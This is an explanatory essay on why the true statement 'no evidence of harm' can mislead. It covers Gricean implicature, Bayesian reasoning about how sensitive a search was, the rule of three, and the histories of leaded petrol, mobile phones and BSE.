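# "No evidence of harm" as a true but misleading statement about technological risk

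## What does "no evidence of harm" say, and what do people take it to mean?

A no-evidence statement is a claim that nobody has found evidence of some harm, as in "there is no evidence that this additive causes cancer". Health officials, regulators, journalists and companies all make such statements. The claim can be true of a chemical that toxicologists have tested for forty years or of one that nobody has tested, and the public may take it as a sign of safety in both cases. British officials repeatedly said there was no evidence that BSE (bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle) could pass to humans, until the government told Parliament in March 1996 of a probable link to a fatal human disease. Companies that build artificial intelligence now make similar claims after testing their systems for dangerous capabilities. Most of the work on how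 such claims mislead comes from logic and the philosophy of language, and psychologists have added a few experiments.

Suppose an engineer announces, "We found no evidence of cracks in the bridge." Her statement is true whether she glanced at the railings while driving across or spent a week checking the steel with an ultrasonic probe, which can detect flaws too small to see. A driver who hears it on the radio will probably feel safer crossing the bridge, and he may feel equally reassured in either case. But only the ultrasonic survey justifies his reassurance, because a glance at the railings reveals almost nothing about the steel.

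### What the speaker asserts and what the hearer infers

The engineer claims only that she looked for evidence and found none. The driver concludes that someone competent looked properly, so the bridge is probably safe, but the engineer's words don't commit her to that.

This is why it would be wrong to call the engineer a liar. To lie, on the usual account, is to assert what one believes to be false, as she would have done if she had claimed to have surveyed the bridge without ever going near it. She did glance at it and reported that truthfully, so at worst she made a misleading true statement, one that leads the audience to a false or unsupported belief. The bridge may be perfectly sound, but a driver who trusts it because of her report of a glance still has no good grounds for his belief. Her words can mislead him without her intending it. Whether she is to blame if she sincerely shares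 his confidence is a separate question.

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how a true sentence can convey more than it literally says. He argued that conversation is cooperative, and that people assume speakers are trying to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. When the literal content of a remark would fall short of that, hearers look for something further that the speaker must have meant, which Grice called an implicature. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) gives an example close to one of Grice's own. A mathematics teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants to study mathematics at university, saying only that James is punctual and polite. The teacher must know how good James is at mathematics, and would surely mention it if it were to his credit. So the reader concludes, without being told, that James is not much good at it.

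The driver's inference about the bridge works in a similar way, and it helps to lay it out step by step:

1. The engineer reports that her search turned up no evidence of cracks.
2. The driver wants to know whether the bridge is safe, and she knows that he does.
3. She also knows how she searched, and he does not.
4. Her report bears on his question only if the search could have found cracks. An engineer who had merely glanced would have no reason to mention it, or would add that she had only glanced.
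5. She did mention it, and she added nothing. So she must have searched well enough.
6. A good search that finds no cracks makes cracks unlikely. So the bridge is probably safe.

The last of these steps is sound. Finding nothing is evidence of safety when the search would probably have found the harm, that is, when its sensitivity is high. The weaker step is the conclusion that she must have searched well enough. It rests entirely on the driver's guess about why she spoke, which assumes a kind of cooperation she may not be offering. The guess fails if the speaker is a press officer who doesn't know what the inspection involved, if a lawyer drafted the sentence to be literally true, or if a reporter has just asked her whether she found any cracks, since she then had to answer and did not choose to raise the subject.

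One mark of an implicature is that the speaker can withdraw it without contradicting herself. "We found no evidence of cracks, but we only looked from the road" is odd but consistent. "We found no evidence of cracks, but we did find a crack" is a contradiction. So the engineer could protect the driver by adding a few words, and she misleads the driver by leaving them out.

Logicians came upon the same gap from another direction, through an argument they have long listed among the fallacies: the argument from ignorance, which concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true. Cummings (2015), in *The Use of “No Evidence” Statements in Public Health*, writes it as

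~KP, therefore ~P

where P is some claim ("genetically modified food is harmful"), K stands for "it is known that", and ~ for "not". The premise is that P is not known. The conclusion is that P is not the case. The word "not" has moved from our knowledge to the world, and the argument does nothing to justify the move. What can justify it, on her account, is two facts about the search that the bare argument omits. The first is closure, which means that the evidence on the subject is complete enough that a real harm would by now have left a trace in it. The other is that somebody has searched that evidence exhaustively. Where both hold, "not known" comes close to "not so". Where either fails, the argument collapses, and the words give no sign of which situation one is in.

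Cummings argues that this form of words appeals to officials because it is usually true and exposes them to little legal or scientific risk. She thinks the hearer's step to "no harm" is "almost automatic", so officials can prompt that conclusion without stating it. She concedes that this is one interpretation of what officials are doing, and possibly an unfair one. Her claim that the step is almost automatic is also a psychological one, and her own data do not fit it well.

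### One phrase for opposite states of knowledge

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, found that headlines about COVID-19 used "no evidence" in two opposite senses. In early 2020, journalists wrote that there was "no evidence" the virus was airborne, meaning that the claim was plausible but nobody had yet done the study that would prove it. Later they wrote that there was "no evidence" that vaccine complications had killed 45,000 people, meaning that the claim had been checked and was false, and that people should stop repeating it. A reader who saw the phrase prove misleading about human-to-human transmission, indoor dining and a new strain has no obvious reason to trust it about vaccines.

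Alexander thinks the confusion goes deeper than careless headlines. Scientists who test a hypothesis start from a null hypothesis, roughly that nothing interesting is going on, and keep it until a study gives them grounds to reject it. This convention is useful for running studies, but outside the laboratory it becomes the idea that anything unstudied is false by default. He challenges readers to define "no evidence" so that it would mislead nobody in any of four cases. No trial had shown that parachutes prevent injury, as a tongue-in-cheek paper in the *BMJ* pointed out. Hundreds of people testify that aliens have abducted them. Homeopathy has dozens of peer-reviewed studies in its favour but contradicts most of chemistry. Nobody has investigated whether Henry VIII had a spleen.

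One commenter on *Zvi's Law of No Evidence*, a post that also criticizes the phrase, objects that "no evidence" is not vague. The commenter argues that it is quite definite to say that nobody has ever offered evidence for Bigfoot that a reasonable person would find compelling. What one should conclude from that depends on how hard people have looked, but the commenter says this is true of any observation and no wording could change it. Another commenter replies that the real problem is that people mean different things by "evidence".

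Both have a point. The Bigfoot sentence is clear because its author spelled out the standard ("a reasonable person would find compelling"), which headline writers rarely do. For the parachute claim to be true, "evidence" has to mean published trials, and for the alien abduction claim, it has to exclude eyewitness accounts. What counts as evidence and how well anyone looked for it both vary from one use to the next without being stated. Grice's account covers the difference in how well anyone looked fairly well. The difference in what counts as evidence is closer to an ordinary ambiguity, and a hearer can get it wrong even when the speaker is fully cooperative.

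In 2013 the physician Scott Braithwaite criticized the phrase "there is no evidence to suggest" in a *JAMA* essay, *EBM's Six Dangerous Words* (EBM is evidence-based medicine). He gives deliberately silly examples: there is no evidence to suggest that ambulances rather than taxis reduce deaths among people with acute internal bleeding, or that looking both ways before crossing a street helps. He separates three things a doctor may mean by the phrase and matches them to the grades that the US Preventive Services Task Force gives to preventive care. A treatment may have been proven to have no benefit (grade D), the evidence may be insufficient to tell (grade I), or the risks may outweigh the benefits for some patients and not for others (grade C). A patient should act differently in each case.

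The adjectives that officials attach to "evidence" narrow the claim in ways that are easy to miss, as examples collected by Cummings show. Ontario's chief medical officer of health wrote in 2010 that there was no *scientific* evidence that low-frequency sound from wind turbines harms health. The World Health Organization (WHO) found in 2006 no *convincing scientific* evidence of harm from the weak signals of mobile-phone base stations, and a British government report of 1999 found no *current* evidence that genetic modification of food is inherently harmful. Somebody who says there is "no convincing evidence" may have plenty of unconvincing evidence, so taken literally this is a weaker claim than plain "no evidence", though it probably sounds weightier. Other versions, such as "not the slightest evidence", make the claim more emphatic. Cummings reads them as signals that the search was especially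 thorough, but a speaker can easily add such emphasis, and it doesn't describe any search. She also thinks that several of the statements she collects were warranted, because expert groups had worked through all the available research without the pressure of a crisis, but a reader could not identify those statements from their wording.

"No evidence" can also suggest danger, when the missing evidence is evidence of protection. In April 2020 the WHO stated that there was no evidence that people who had recovered from COVID-19 and had antibodies were protected from a second infection. Governments were then considering "immunity passports", which would have let recovered people move about freely. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* points out that the statement could mean that scientists had looked for immunity and not found it, in which case there was probably none, or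 that they had not yet looked. It argues that this ambiguity let the WHO suggest a pessimistic view of immunity without predicting anything.

Evidence of absence can be hard to distinguish from absence of evidence, even when nobody is trying to blur the difference. Martin Burton, writing for the blog Evidently Cochrane, imagines a trial of a pill called unicornal that is supposed to let people see in the dark. Afterwards, one person in the treated group can do so, and so can one person in the placebo group. Burton admits that it is difficult to tell the difference between saying that the trial shows unicornal does not work and saying that the trial does not show that it works. The first statement reports evidence of absence, and the second reports an absence of evidence. Without the size of the trial, a null result supports only the second.

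### Would "no reason" be a better phrase?

Some readers check official statements by replacing "no evidence" with "no reason" and seeing whether the sentence still sounds true. If the new version is absurd, they conclude that the original was misleading.

The check works well on some of the cases above. "There is no reason to think that parachutes prevent injuries" is ridiculous, and so is the version about looking both ways before crossing the street. "Reason" includes theory, analogy and everyday experience as well as published studies, so the substitution broadens the claim and exposes any ordinary knowledge that the narrow version left out. The check also gives the right result for homeopathy, since most people who know some chemistry will agree that there is no reason to think it works.

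In the bridge example, "There is no reason to think the bridge is cracked" sounds as acceptable after a glance as after an ultrasonic survey, because the driver has no independent knowledge of the steel that would make the sentence sound false. The check therefore detects when a speaker ignores reasons the hearer already has, but not when the speaker never looked and the hearer has no way to look either. Most new technologies and diseases are like the bridge in this respect.

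Some evidence suggests that "no reason" also carries the same implicature as "no evidence". Cummings treats it as a variant and cites the logician George Schedler, who observed in 1980 that readers take "there is no reason to believe P" to imply that there is reason to believe P false. After the announcement of March 1996, the British government's expert committee used the phrase this way when it advised ministers that there was "no reason to believe that children are particularly susceptible to BSE". A parent could not have applied the substitution to that sentence, because it doesn't contain the words "no evidence".

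### Experiments on reasoning from missing evidence

The effect of a no-evidence statement depends on how people reason when they learn that somebody found nothing. If they treated every argument from ignorance as equally good, the public would be as gullible as Cummings's account of officials implies. If they rejected all such arguments, as logic textbooks used to recommend, no-evidence statements would reassure nobody.

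The psychologists Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argued that neither reaction would be rational. The strength of the argument should depend on how much evidence there is and what one believed beforehand, as Bayes' rule for revising beliefs requires. They tested this with invented dialogues, including one about whether a drug has side effects. They varied whether the argument was positive (a toxic effect appeared, so the drug is toxic) or negative (none appeared, so it isn't), whether it rested on one test or fifty, and how firmly the character hearing it already believed the conclusion. People found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, gave more weight to fifty tests than to one, and took account of the character's starting belief. The preference for positive arguments can also be rational, because many real tests rarely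 raise a false alarm but often miss an effect that exists.

The earlier experiment covered only two topics, which is a thin basis for a general claim, and its contrast between one test and fifty was hard to overlook. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, repeated it with less obvious materials. Seventy-three students and staff at Cardiff University read dialogues on four subjects, including cloning and the privatisation of public transport, and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced a character should now be. The evidence came either from a good source, such as a research body, or from a poor one, such as a television interview with passers-by. All three effects appeared again, but their sizes differed greatly. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. Firmer prior belief raised the average from 4.32 to 4.47, and a better source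 raised it from 3.21 to 5.58.

That last gap matters for no-evidence statements because they tend to come from chief medical officers and expert committees. An audience that gives the source so much weight will be inclined to assume that the search for evidence was of matching quality. One reservation is that the source in the negative dialogues claimed, for instance, that privatisation is *not* beneficial, which is a reported negative finding rather than the absence of any report.

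A second experiment by the same researchers dealt more directly with arguments from silence. Seventy-two undergraduates judged what follows when a record does or does not mention something: a train stop in a timetable, a procedure in hospital notes, a book in a library catalogue, or a secret treaty in newspaper archives. The records differ in closure. A timetable lists every stop, so a missing stop means the train doesn't stop there, whereas nobody expects newspapers to list every secret treaty. Both the ratings and the gap between positive and negative arguments varied a good deal with the type of record. Arguments from silence were always rated weaker than arguments from an explicit entry. Yet even the form that textbooks treat as the pure fallacy (ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't) was rated fairly strong in the right setting. Students gave 6.16 to the inference that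 a book is there because the catalogue does not rule it out, against 4.0 for the inference that it is absent because the catalogue does not list it. The researchers conclude that such an argument is bad because of the probabilities involved, not its logical form. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) later extended the theory to other traditional fallacies.

Harris and colleagues tested whether a speaker's knowledge affects how people interpret faint praise. Ninety-five Cardiff undergraduates read a fictional application to study mathematics at Newcastle University, rated whether the applicant should get a place, and then read a reference. In one group, the reference came from his mathematics teacher and praised him only for being punctual and trying to look smart, and ratings fell. In a second group, the same praise came from a personal tutor who saw him once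 a term, and ratings did not reliably change. In a third group, the teacher praised his mathematical ability at length before mentioning his punctuality, and ratings rose.

So readers drew a conclusion from silence when the silent person would have known, and otherwise mostly did not. The paper gives the condition as P(n|h) < P(n|¬h), where h is the hypothesis that the applicant is a good mathematician and n is the referee's silence about it. Silence counts against h only if it is less likely when h is true. For the bridge, h is "the steel is cracked" and n is the engineer's silence about cracks. If she would have found and reported any cracks, her silence is evidence against them. If she could not have found them, she would have been silent either way, and the driver has learned nothing. The participants' own estimates of these probabilities predicted their ratings moderately well (correlation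 0.43). The difference between teacher and tutor is less secure than it looks, since it was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts a difference only in the predicted direction.

All these participants were told, or could easily guess, what sort of search or speaker was involved. The one experiment that used no-evidence statements about health gave readers even more of this information. Cummings gave 879 adults aged 18 to 65 a questionnaire with eight short passages, each ending in a claim that there was no evidence of some harm or cause. Four passages came from real controversies and four were invented. She varied how complete the evidence was (closure) and whether someone had reviewed it thoroughly. In the passage about a new asthma drug, for example, several thousand people had taken part in trials on two continents and an independent committee had reviewed all the results.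 Readers then answered yes, no or don't know when asked whether the drug was safe. Cummings presented the passages as a reading-comprehension test so that people would not look for logical errors. The table gives the share who accepted the conclusion that the no-evidence statement suggested.

| What the passage described | Invented case | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence complete, search thorough | 68.4% (asthma drug) | 71.4% (scrapie, a sheep disease related to BSE) |
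| Evidence complete, search limited | 33% (food additive) | 17.6% (genetically modified food) |
| Evidence incomplete, search thorough | 16.6% (source of a food-poisoning outbreak) | 25.3% (swine flu vaccine) |
| Evidence incomplete, search limited | 10.3% (factory effluent) | 20% (BSE) |

Thoroughness on both counts made a very large difference, but nearly a third of readers still would not accept that the drug was safe. People's written explanations suggest that they had thought about the search. A 50-year-old man with a secondary education compared BSE to asbestosis, which can appear thirty years after exposure, and asked how anyone could know so soon. Others noticed that the scientist who vouched for the food additive had not read most of the literature on it.

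Cummings concludes that the public is "reasonably adept" at judging these arguments, and the table broadly supports this. But among the real cases, the BSE passage, which should have been accepted least often, was accepted slightly more often than the one about genetically modified food, even though respondents were reading about the late 1980s with hindsight. Each condition had only one real and one invented passage, so the effect of the search can't be separated from the effect of the topic. The reported figures also include only "accept" and "reject", though readers could tick "don't know". Those answers were presumably counted as "reject", which would group people who suspended judgement with people who thought the product dangerous.

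A simpler explanation for the sharp drop below the top row is that people are hard to reassure once they can see that the search for harm was incomplete. She attributes the drop to people's trouble with double negatives ("no evidence that it is unsafe"), but that seems unlikely, because the asthma passage ended in the same kind of double negative and two-thirds of readers coped with it.

But they could see the gap because Cummings had described it. Radio listeners who hear a no-evidence statement aren't told who read what. *Making Absence Visible* (2026) reviews work on the feature-positive effect, the tendency to detect a cue's presence more readily than its absence, and to overlook missing information unless something prompts a search for it. Listeners who would have scoffed at the scientist who had not read the literature may never think to ask whether the one on the radio has.

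Nobody appears to have tested how people interpret the bare phrase. The nearest recent work, two experiments by Hunsberger, Geraci and Vaid (2026) in *Communicating scientific findings with the public*, compares tentative with assertive wording in corrections of health misconceptions. A direct test would be easy to run. One group would read that engineers found no evidence of cracks in a bridge. Two other groups would read the same sentence with a description of the search, either a glance or an ultrasonic survey. If the account drawn from Grice is right, the first group should respond much like the ultrasound group. If it responds more like the glance group, the public is warier than Cummings's account of an almost automatic inference suggests.

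She does offer some rougher evidence. The announcement of March 1996 caused widespread dismay, which she takes as a sign that many people had drawn the conclusion that officials never quite stated. She may well be right. But she also quotes the public inquiry into BSE, led by Lord Phillips, which found that the government's reassurances repeated both that there was no evidence that BSE could pass to humans and that "It is safe to eat beef". The second statement claimed outright that beef was safe, so it could have misled people without their inferring anything.

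## When does finding nothing show that something is safe?

When an engineer finds no cracks in a bridge, a driver can use Bayes' rule to work out how much safer to feel. He needs to know how likely cracks were before the search and the sensitivity of the search, meaning the probability that the engineer would have found cracks if the bridge had any.

Take a food additive instead. Call the prior probability that it is dangerous p, and the sensitivity of the safety test s. A null result can come about in two ways. Either the additive is dangerous and the test missed it, which has probability p(1 − s), or the additive is safe and the test correctly found nothing, which has probability 1 − p if the test never raises a false alarm. After a null result, the probability of danger is the share of the total that comes from missed dangers:

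P(danger | null result) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 20%, so that 200 of 1,000 such additives are dangerous. A test with 90% sensitivity catches 180 of these, misses 20, and clears all 800 safe additives. An additive that passes therefore has a 20/820, or about 2.4%, chance of being dangerous. A test with 10% sensitivity catches only 20 dangerous additives and misses 180, so an additive that passes has a 180/980, or about 18%, chance of being dangerous. With either test, the manufacturer of an additive that passes can truthfully say it found no evidence of harm.

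| Sensitivity of the test | Danger after a null result, if 20% before | Danger after a null result, if 80% before |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 18% | 78% |
| 50% | 11% | 67% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 29% |
| 99% | 0.25% | 3.8% |

The right-hand column might apply to a chemical closely related to a known poison. Such a chemical would still look fairly dangerous after passing a good test. False alarms make less difference. If the 90% test also wrongly flagged one safe additive in ten, the 2.4% would rise only to 2.7%.

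The formula also shows why the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can be wrong. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, repeated it in 2002 about the weapons that inspectors had failed to find in Iraq. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that the saying fails whenever the evidence is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, the same condition that makes a teacher's silence in a reference informative. Bears leave tracks in snow, so clean snow around a cabin makes a recent visit from a bear less likely. But if a friend in the cabin covers up bear tracks, clean snow is equally likely with or without a bear. The proof shows only that the probability falls, not by how much, and a fall from 20% to 18% is of little use.

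Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, argues against the view that missing evidence counts only when one strongly expected to find some. He says that scientists who study the distant past draw conclusions from missing evidence even when they had little expectation of finding any, and he defends the practice because it helps them investigate the other assumptions on which a hypothesis depends. That may be a good reason to keep investigating, but it gives a consumer no reason to feel safer. Bayes' rule doesn't require a strong expectation of finding evidence, so a weak search that finds no harm is still evidence of safety, though only weak evidence.

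### When the sensitivity is a guess

In practice somebody has to estimate the sensitivity, and the estimate can be badly wrong. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard, and it took almost two years to find the wreck. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they used each failed search to update their estimate of where it might lie. They spread the probability over 75,000 possible positions. After each failed search, they multiplied the probability of each position by the chance that the searchers would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to one. This is the same calculation as for the additive, with 75,000 hypotheses instead of two.

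In one of these searches, two ships had listened for the beacons on the plane's flight recorders. Stone and colleagues estimated that the sensors would pick up a working beacon within 1,730 metres nine times out of ten. They went no higher because earlier estimates by manufacturers and operators had tended to be optimistic. They also allowed a 20% chance that each beacon had not survived the crash. They put the overall sensitivity at 77%, so each position the ships had covered kept only 23% of its weight before rescaling. The wreck was in the area the ships had covered. One of the beacons gave no signal when investigators recovered it and connected it to a charged battery, so the ships probably could not have detected the wreck.

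The analysts had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed both had failed, and the wreck lay in a high-probability part of that map. They later thought they should have accounted for this doubt in a single calculation.

In the additive example, suppose the laboratory believes that its test has 90% sensitivity, but there is a 30% chance that the test doesn't work at all on this class of chemical. One null result then lowers the probability of danger from 20% to 8.5%. If the test were certain to work, one null result would lower it to 2.4%, and three independent null results would lower it to about one in 4,000. With the 30% chance that the test doesn't work, repeating it can never lower the probability below about 7%, because a test that doesn't work on the chemical gives a null result every time.

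### What a run of clean trials allows

Often people know that a harm is possible and want to know how often it occurs. If none of n independent trials produced the harm, one can be 95% confident that its rate is at most about 3/n. The statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues presented it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995).

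The derivation is short. If the harm occurs in a fraction r of trials, the chance of avoiding it in all n of them is (1 − r)^n. The upper bound is the value of r at which a completely clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The rule uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without harm, the rule gives an upper limit of 1% on the rate of harm. After ten, it gives 30%, while the exact formula gives about 26%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule only for more than 30 trials.

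After 300 clean trials, the true rate of harm may be far below 1%, or zero, but the trials cannot rule out a rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 cases of harm over a million uses. If something goes wrong once in 10,000 uses, 300 trials will come out clean 97% of the time, and a million uses will still produce about 100 cases. Lowering the upper limit on the rate to one in a million takes three million clean trials.

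Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published reports of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the reports included an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the report. One team of surgeons had called the keyhole operation "the method of choice" for appendicitis. Eypasch and colleagues thought such a statement was premature or even irresponsible if it rested on a single series of patients.

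The rule can also be too pessimistic. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, reconsidered an example from the 1983 paper. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent is introduced, and none of the first 167 patients reacts to it. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old agent, but nobody who knew the old agent would have expected a rate that high. Winkler and colleagues assume that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its rate is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, that 95% limit falls to 0.11%, and their best estimate is 0.022%.

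That best estimate is only about a seventh of the old agent's risk, which seems a lot to conclude from 167 patients. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, a clean run of that length would still happen 78% of the time. Most of the fall must come from the shape of the prior they chose, which puts nearly all its weight near zero. They do show that other priors with the same average never put the limit above 0.4%, so the rule of three was too pessimistic here. But all these priors are based on the old agent's risk. British scientists reasoned similarly when they judged the risk of BSE largely by the sheep disease scrapie, as Cummings (2013) describes in *Public health reasoning*. This approach can't be used for a technology with no close relative.

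Winkler and colleagues also show that a bound that looks cautious can give false reassurance. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for certain genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the rule of three's upper bound on the false positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder is 1.8%, but with their best estimate of the rate, it is 5.3%. The upper bound gives the lower figure because a higher false positive rate makes a positive result less likely to be correct.

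### Harms that also happen without the product

The rule of three works for a harm with an unmistakable cause, such as an artery that a surgeon has cut. It doesn't work for leukaemia, which some people develop whether or not they live near a power line, so researchers have to compare people who were exposed with people who weren't. In such studies, the counterpart of sensitivity is statistical power, the probability of finding a statistically significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

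Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, criticized doctors for calling a trial "negative" when it had only failed to find a significant difference. In one of their examples, researchers compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation had suggested that they needed 1,800 patients, but they used 100. With so few patients, they had a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they were looking for was real, and the same chance if the treatments were identical. A null result was therefore equally likely in both cases, so by Bayes' rule it gave no evidence about whether that difference existed. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data, included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

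Other trials have had the same problem. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that had not found significant differences. Only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks found a significant effect, yet the combined results of all 24 showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Trials are usually worse at detecting harms than benefits, because researchers choose the size of a trial to detect the benefit, as a post on the BMJ blog points out.

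Writing in August 1995, Altman and Bland worried about the possible transmission of BSE from cows, among other cases. They recommend first asking whether "no evidence" means that there is no information at all. If there are data, they advise looking at the estimated size of the effect and its confidence interval. They add that the importance of proper studies depends on how serious the supposed harm is and how many people are exposed to it, which made beef an obvious priority for study.

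An ordinary significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. Other methods can provide evidence that an effect is absent or too small to matter. In an equivalence test, researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter and check whether the data rule out anything that large. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* applied Bayes factors to 43 null results from the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On average, these results were strong evidence that the treatment had no effect, but the strength varied a great deal, and larger trials generally gave stronger evidence.

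Scientists can also be too modest about a null result. After some researchers linked XMRV, a virus related to mouse viruses, to chronic fatigue syndrome, others ran blinded tests and found no sign of it in patients or healthy people. They put "Absence of evidence" in the title of their paper, but *A cautionary tale of virus and disease* argues that they had "firm evidence of absence".

### Four kinds of weak search

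A search can have low sensitivity for four quite different reasons, and running more of the same tests cures only one of them.

Sometimes nobody has looked for harm, so the chance of detecting it is zero. *Glycyrrhizic Acid Class Compounds in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy*, a 2026 review of a possible addition to cancer treatment, uses different wording for studies that its search did not find and for measurements that nobody has yet made. It also gives the date of the search so that readers can check it.

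The rule of three and power calculations address the problem of having too few trials, which running more trials fixes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how many patients were in the study and for how long, and also how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. Adding patients doesn't help if the study measures the wrong thing. A quality-of-life questionnaire, for example, may show that patients feel well without revealing that a drug is damaging their livers, even if 10,000 people fill it in. Tests of AI models can go wrong in a similar way if they record what a model did and not what it could have done.

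Finally, the harm may appear only after the study ends. If a chemical takes fifteen years to cause cancer, a two-year study of a million people will find no cases caused by it, and the rule of three will still give an upper bound of three in a million. That bound is correct for the first two years but misleading about the long-term risk. Researchers can sometimes shorten the wait by looking for early signs of damage, but they have to know which signs to look for.

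### Leaded petrol and mobile phones

General Motors and Standard Oil formed a joint company to sell leaded petrol in August 1924. That October, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*, seven men died and 33 went to hospital after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey, and at least a dozen more workers died at other plants. These deaths showed that the concentrated additive could kill, but not whether the small amounts in petrol would harm the public. In 1926 the US Public Health Service concluded that those amounts posed no immediate threat, which did not rule out slow poisoning. Within a few years, nearly all American petrol contained lead.

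For the next half-century, most of the research on the question came from Robert Kehoe, a physician paid by the industry. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, traces to Kehoe the principle that only hard facts about harm should count, not conjecture, and argues that it led the lead industry to regulate itself voluntarily. In *Statement Concerning the Hygienic Aspects of Lead in the Human Environment*, Kehoe tried to correct the impression that little information existed. He was right that there was more, and he had collected much of it himself.

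Kehoe found lead in the blood of workers in Dayton, Ohio, who did not handle the additive, and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. When critics objected that these workers were contaminated too, he went to a rural village in Mexico for another comparison. But by the 1960s the geochemist Clair Patterson was arguing that people in industrial societies carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors, and that nearly every modern environment was contaminated. If Patterson was right, Kehoe had no unexposed group to compare with, and finding lead in everyone could not show that it was a normal part of the body.

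A study can miss most of a harm if its comparison group is also exposed. Suppose an ailment affects 10% of people with no lead in their bodies, 15% of people with the amount that everyone in a modern city carries, and 16% of people who work with lead. Comparing lead workers with other city dwellers would show a difference of one percentage point, which looks trivial, and would miss the five-point increase that both groups share. A larger study of the same two groups would only measure the one-point difference more precisely.

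Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, describes Kehoe as the lead industry's designated spokesman. Needleman was a party to the dispute, since his 1979 study had found that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests. The study compared children with different amounts of lead, so it did not need a group with none.

The early evidence that mobile phones were safe was as weak as the evidence for leaded petrol. In the early 1990s, "no evidence that phones cause brain tumours" was based on a few years of use by a small number of people. Billions of people have used phones since then. A Danish study linked the records of about 358,000 subscribers to the national cancer register, and a British study followed about 776,000 women. Neither found that phone users had more brain tumours overall.

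The Danish study counted people with company phones as non-users, a weakness much like Kehoe's. Interphone, an interview-based study in 13 countries, found more gliomas (a type of brain tumour) among the heaviest tenth of callers, but fewer among regular users as a whole than among other people. Since phones are unlikely to protect against cancer, the likelier explanation is bias in who took part and how well they remembered their calls.

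National cancer registers offer a check that doesn't rely on comparison groups or memory. If phones caused many brain tumours, rates should have climbed steeply some years after almost everyone bought one, and they haven't. Burton allows researchers to conclude that a treatment "does not work" for practical purposes when a large body of evidence from many patients shows no detectable difference, because any remaining effect must be trivially small. The evidence now supports a similar conclusion about phones and brain tumours, at least for ordinary use by adults over a couple of decades. There is less evidence to rule out a very small increase in risk, or a tumour that takes forty years to develop.

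## What was the British public told about BSE, and what had been checked?

Early in 1988, a senior official at the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, the department in charge of BSE, wrote in a minute to colleagues that there was no evidence that people could catch the disease, "but we cannot say there is no risk". The official also wrote that the ministry had to face the possibility that BSE might jump to another species. *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, by the science policy researchers van Zwanenberg and Millstone, quotes the minute from the papers of the Phillips Inquiry.

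It would have made a good public statement. The second half prevents the driver's inference about the bridge by making clear that the search so far could not settle the question. Over the next eight years, the British public often heard the first half but rarely the second. Ministers also made some claims that neither half supported.

### The first year

The ministry officially acknowledged the first cases of BSE in November 1986. The brains of the dead cows resembled those of sheep with scrapie, a fatal disease that British flocks had carried for more than 200 years. Both diseases belong to a small group that also includes Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and untreatable brain disease in people. The ministry's scientists suspected that the cows had caught BSE from their feed, which contained the rendered remains of sheep and cattle. They soon confirmed that feed was the main route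 of infection, although the origin of BSE is still unclear.

At first the ministry told the public almost nothing. A ministry scientist later recalled that the Central Veterinary Laboratory put its staff under strict confidentiality in December 1986. Officials decided not to require farmers to report the disease, partly because one official feared the public would take such a requirement as a sign that meat or milk was dangerous. Most doctors and most scientists outside the ministry did not learn about BSE until early 1988.

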